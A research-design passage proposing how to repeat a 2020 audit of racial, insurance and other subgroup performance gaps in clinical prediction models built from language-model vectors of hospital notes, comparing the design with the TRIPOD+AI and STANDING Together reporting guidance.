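A repeat should use a current language model with openly available weights, because the team needs its internal vectors. Many such models can read far more than BERT's 512 tokens at once, so the team might no longer need to merge scores from up to 30 pieces of text. The team should also run the new model on the original pieces, to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of reading more text at once.

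The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a 27-item reporting checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, already covers some of what the study would need. The right-hand column below compares the proposed design with that checklist.

| Part of the study | Proposed design | Does the checklist ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text representations | Vectors from the current model, the 2020 model and an untrained network; word counts; age and severity scores alone | No |
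| Random seeds | 20 per head | No |
| Group sizes | True cases and smallest detectable gap for each group and task | Partly: numbers of patients and cases in each analysis |
| Results | Size of every gap, with an interval and a tolerance set in advance | Partly: performance with intervals for key subgroups |
| Threshold | Chosen for a stated clinical use | Partly: how the threshold was chosen, and why |
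| Insurance | Medicaid against private insurance under 65, matched by age | No |
| Second hospital | Original heads and heads retrained there | Partly: differences between sites, if examined |

Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) present the 29 STANDING Together recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. They recommend that dataset curators document the limits of their data, and that developers test how their choices affect performance across groups, particularly those with worse health outcomes. They also warn that mixed categories such as "other" can hide small groups, a problem the 2020 audit had. The recommendations don't specifically require comparison representations, repeated seeds or age matching either. Marzyeh Ghassemi co-wrote the 2020 audit and both sets of guidance.

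The most useful result would be the difference between the subgroup gaps under two representations. If the recall gap for Hispanic patients were 12 points with the current model's vectors and 10 points with word counts, the pretrained model would appear to add 2 points. The team should compare the representations at the same overall flag rate and bootstrap this difference directly. Patients who are hard to classify with either representation would affect both gaps, so part of the noise would cancel.

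Excluding combined tasks such as "any disease" leaves 51 tasks. Training heads on these with five representations, 20 seeds and five-fold cross-validation would require 25,500 heads. This is feasible because the heads are small and can share stored vectors.

The audit should also repeat the insurance comparison with heads that don't receive age or severity scores. If a gap remains after matching by age, clinicians could review a sample of records from both groups for label errors.

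A second hospital would add patients and show whether the gaps depend on the Boston hospital's notes and coding. Auditors could test the original heads there to see whether their gaps carry over, and retrain the heads on local notes to see whether similar gaps arise.

Even with more data, an audit may reach no conclusion about most groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict death from structured records, using MIMIC-IV and records from 208 other hospitals. It examined 158 groups among about 50,000 test admissions. The difference between the models' AUROCs was distinguishable from a preset minimum in nine groups. Only one of the nine, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was also large enough for adequate statistical power.

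The databases also used different categories for race and ethnicity, so Adu Bonsu had to merge them into a shared list. Patients whose race or ethnicity was not recorded were placed in "Unknown/Other". Anyone repeating the 57-task study should publish their list of categories before training and report how many patients each hospital contributes to each category, so that readers can tell whether a change in a performance gap might come from a change in how patients were categorized.
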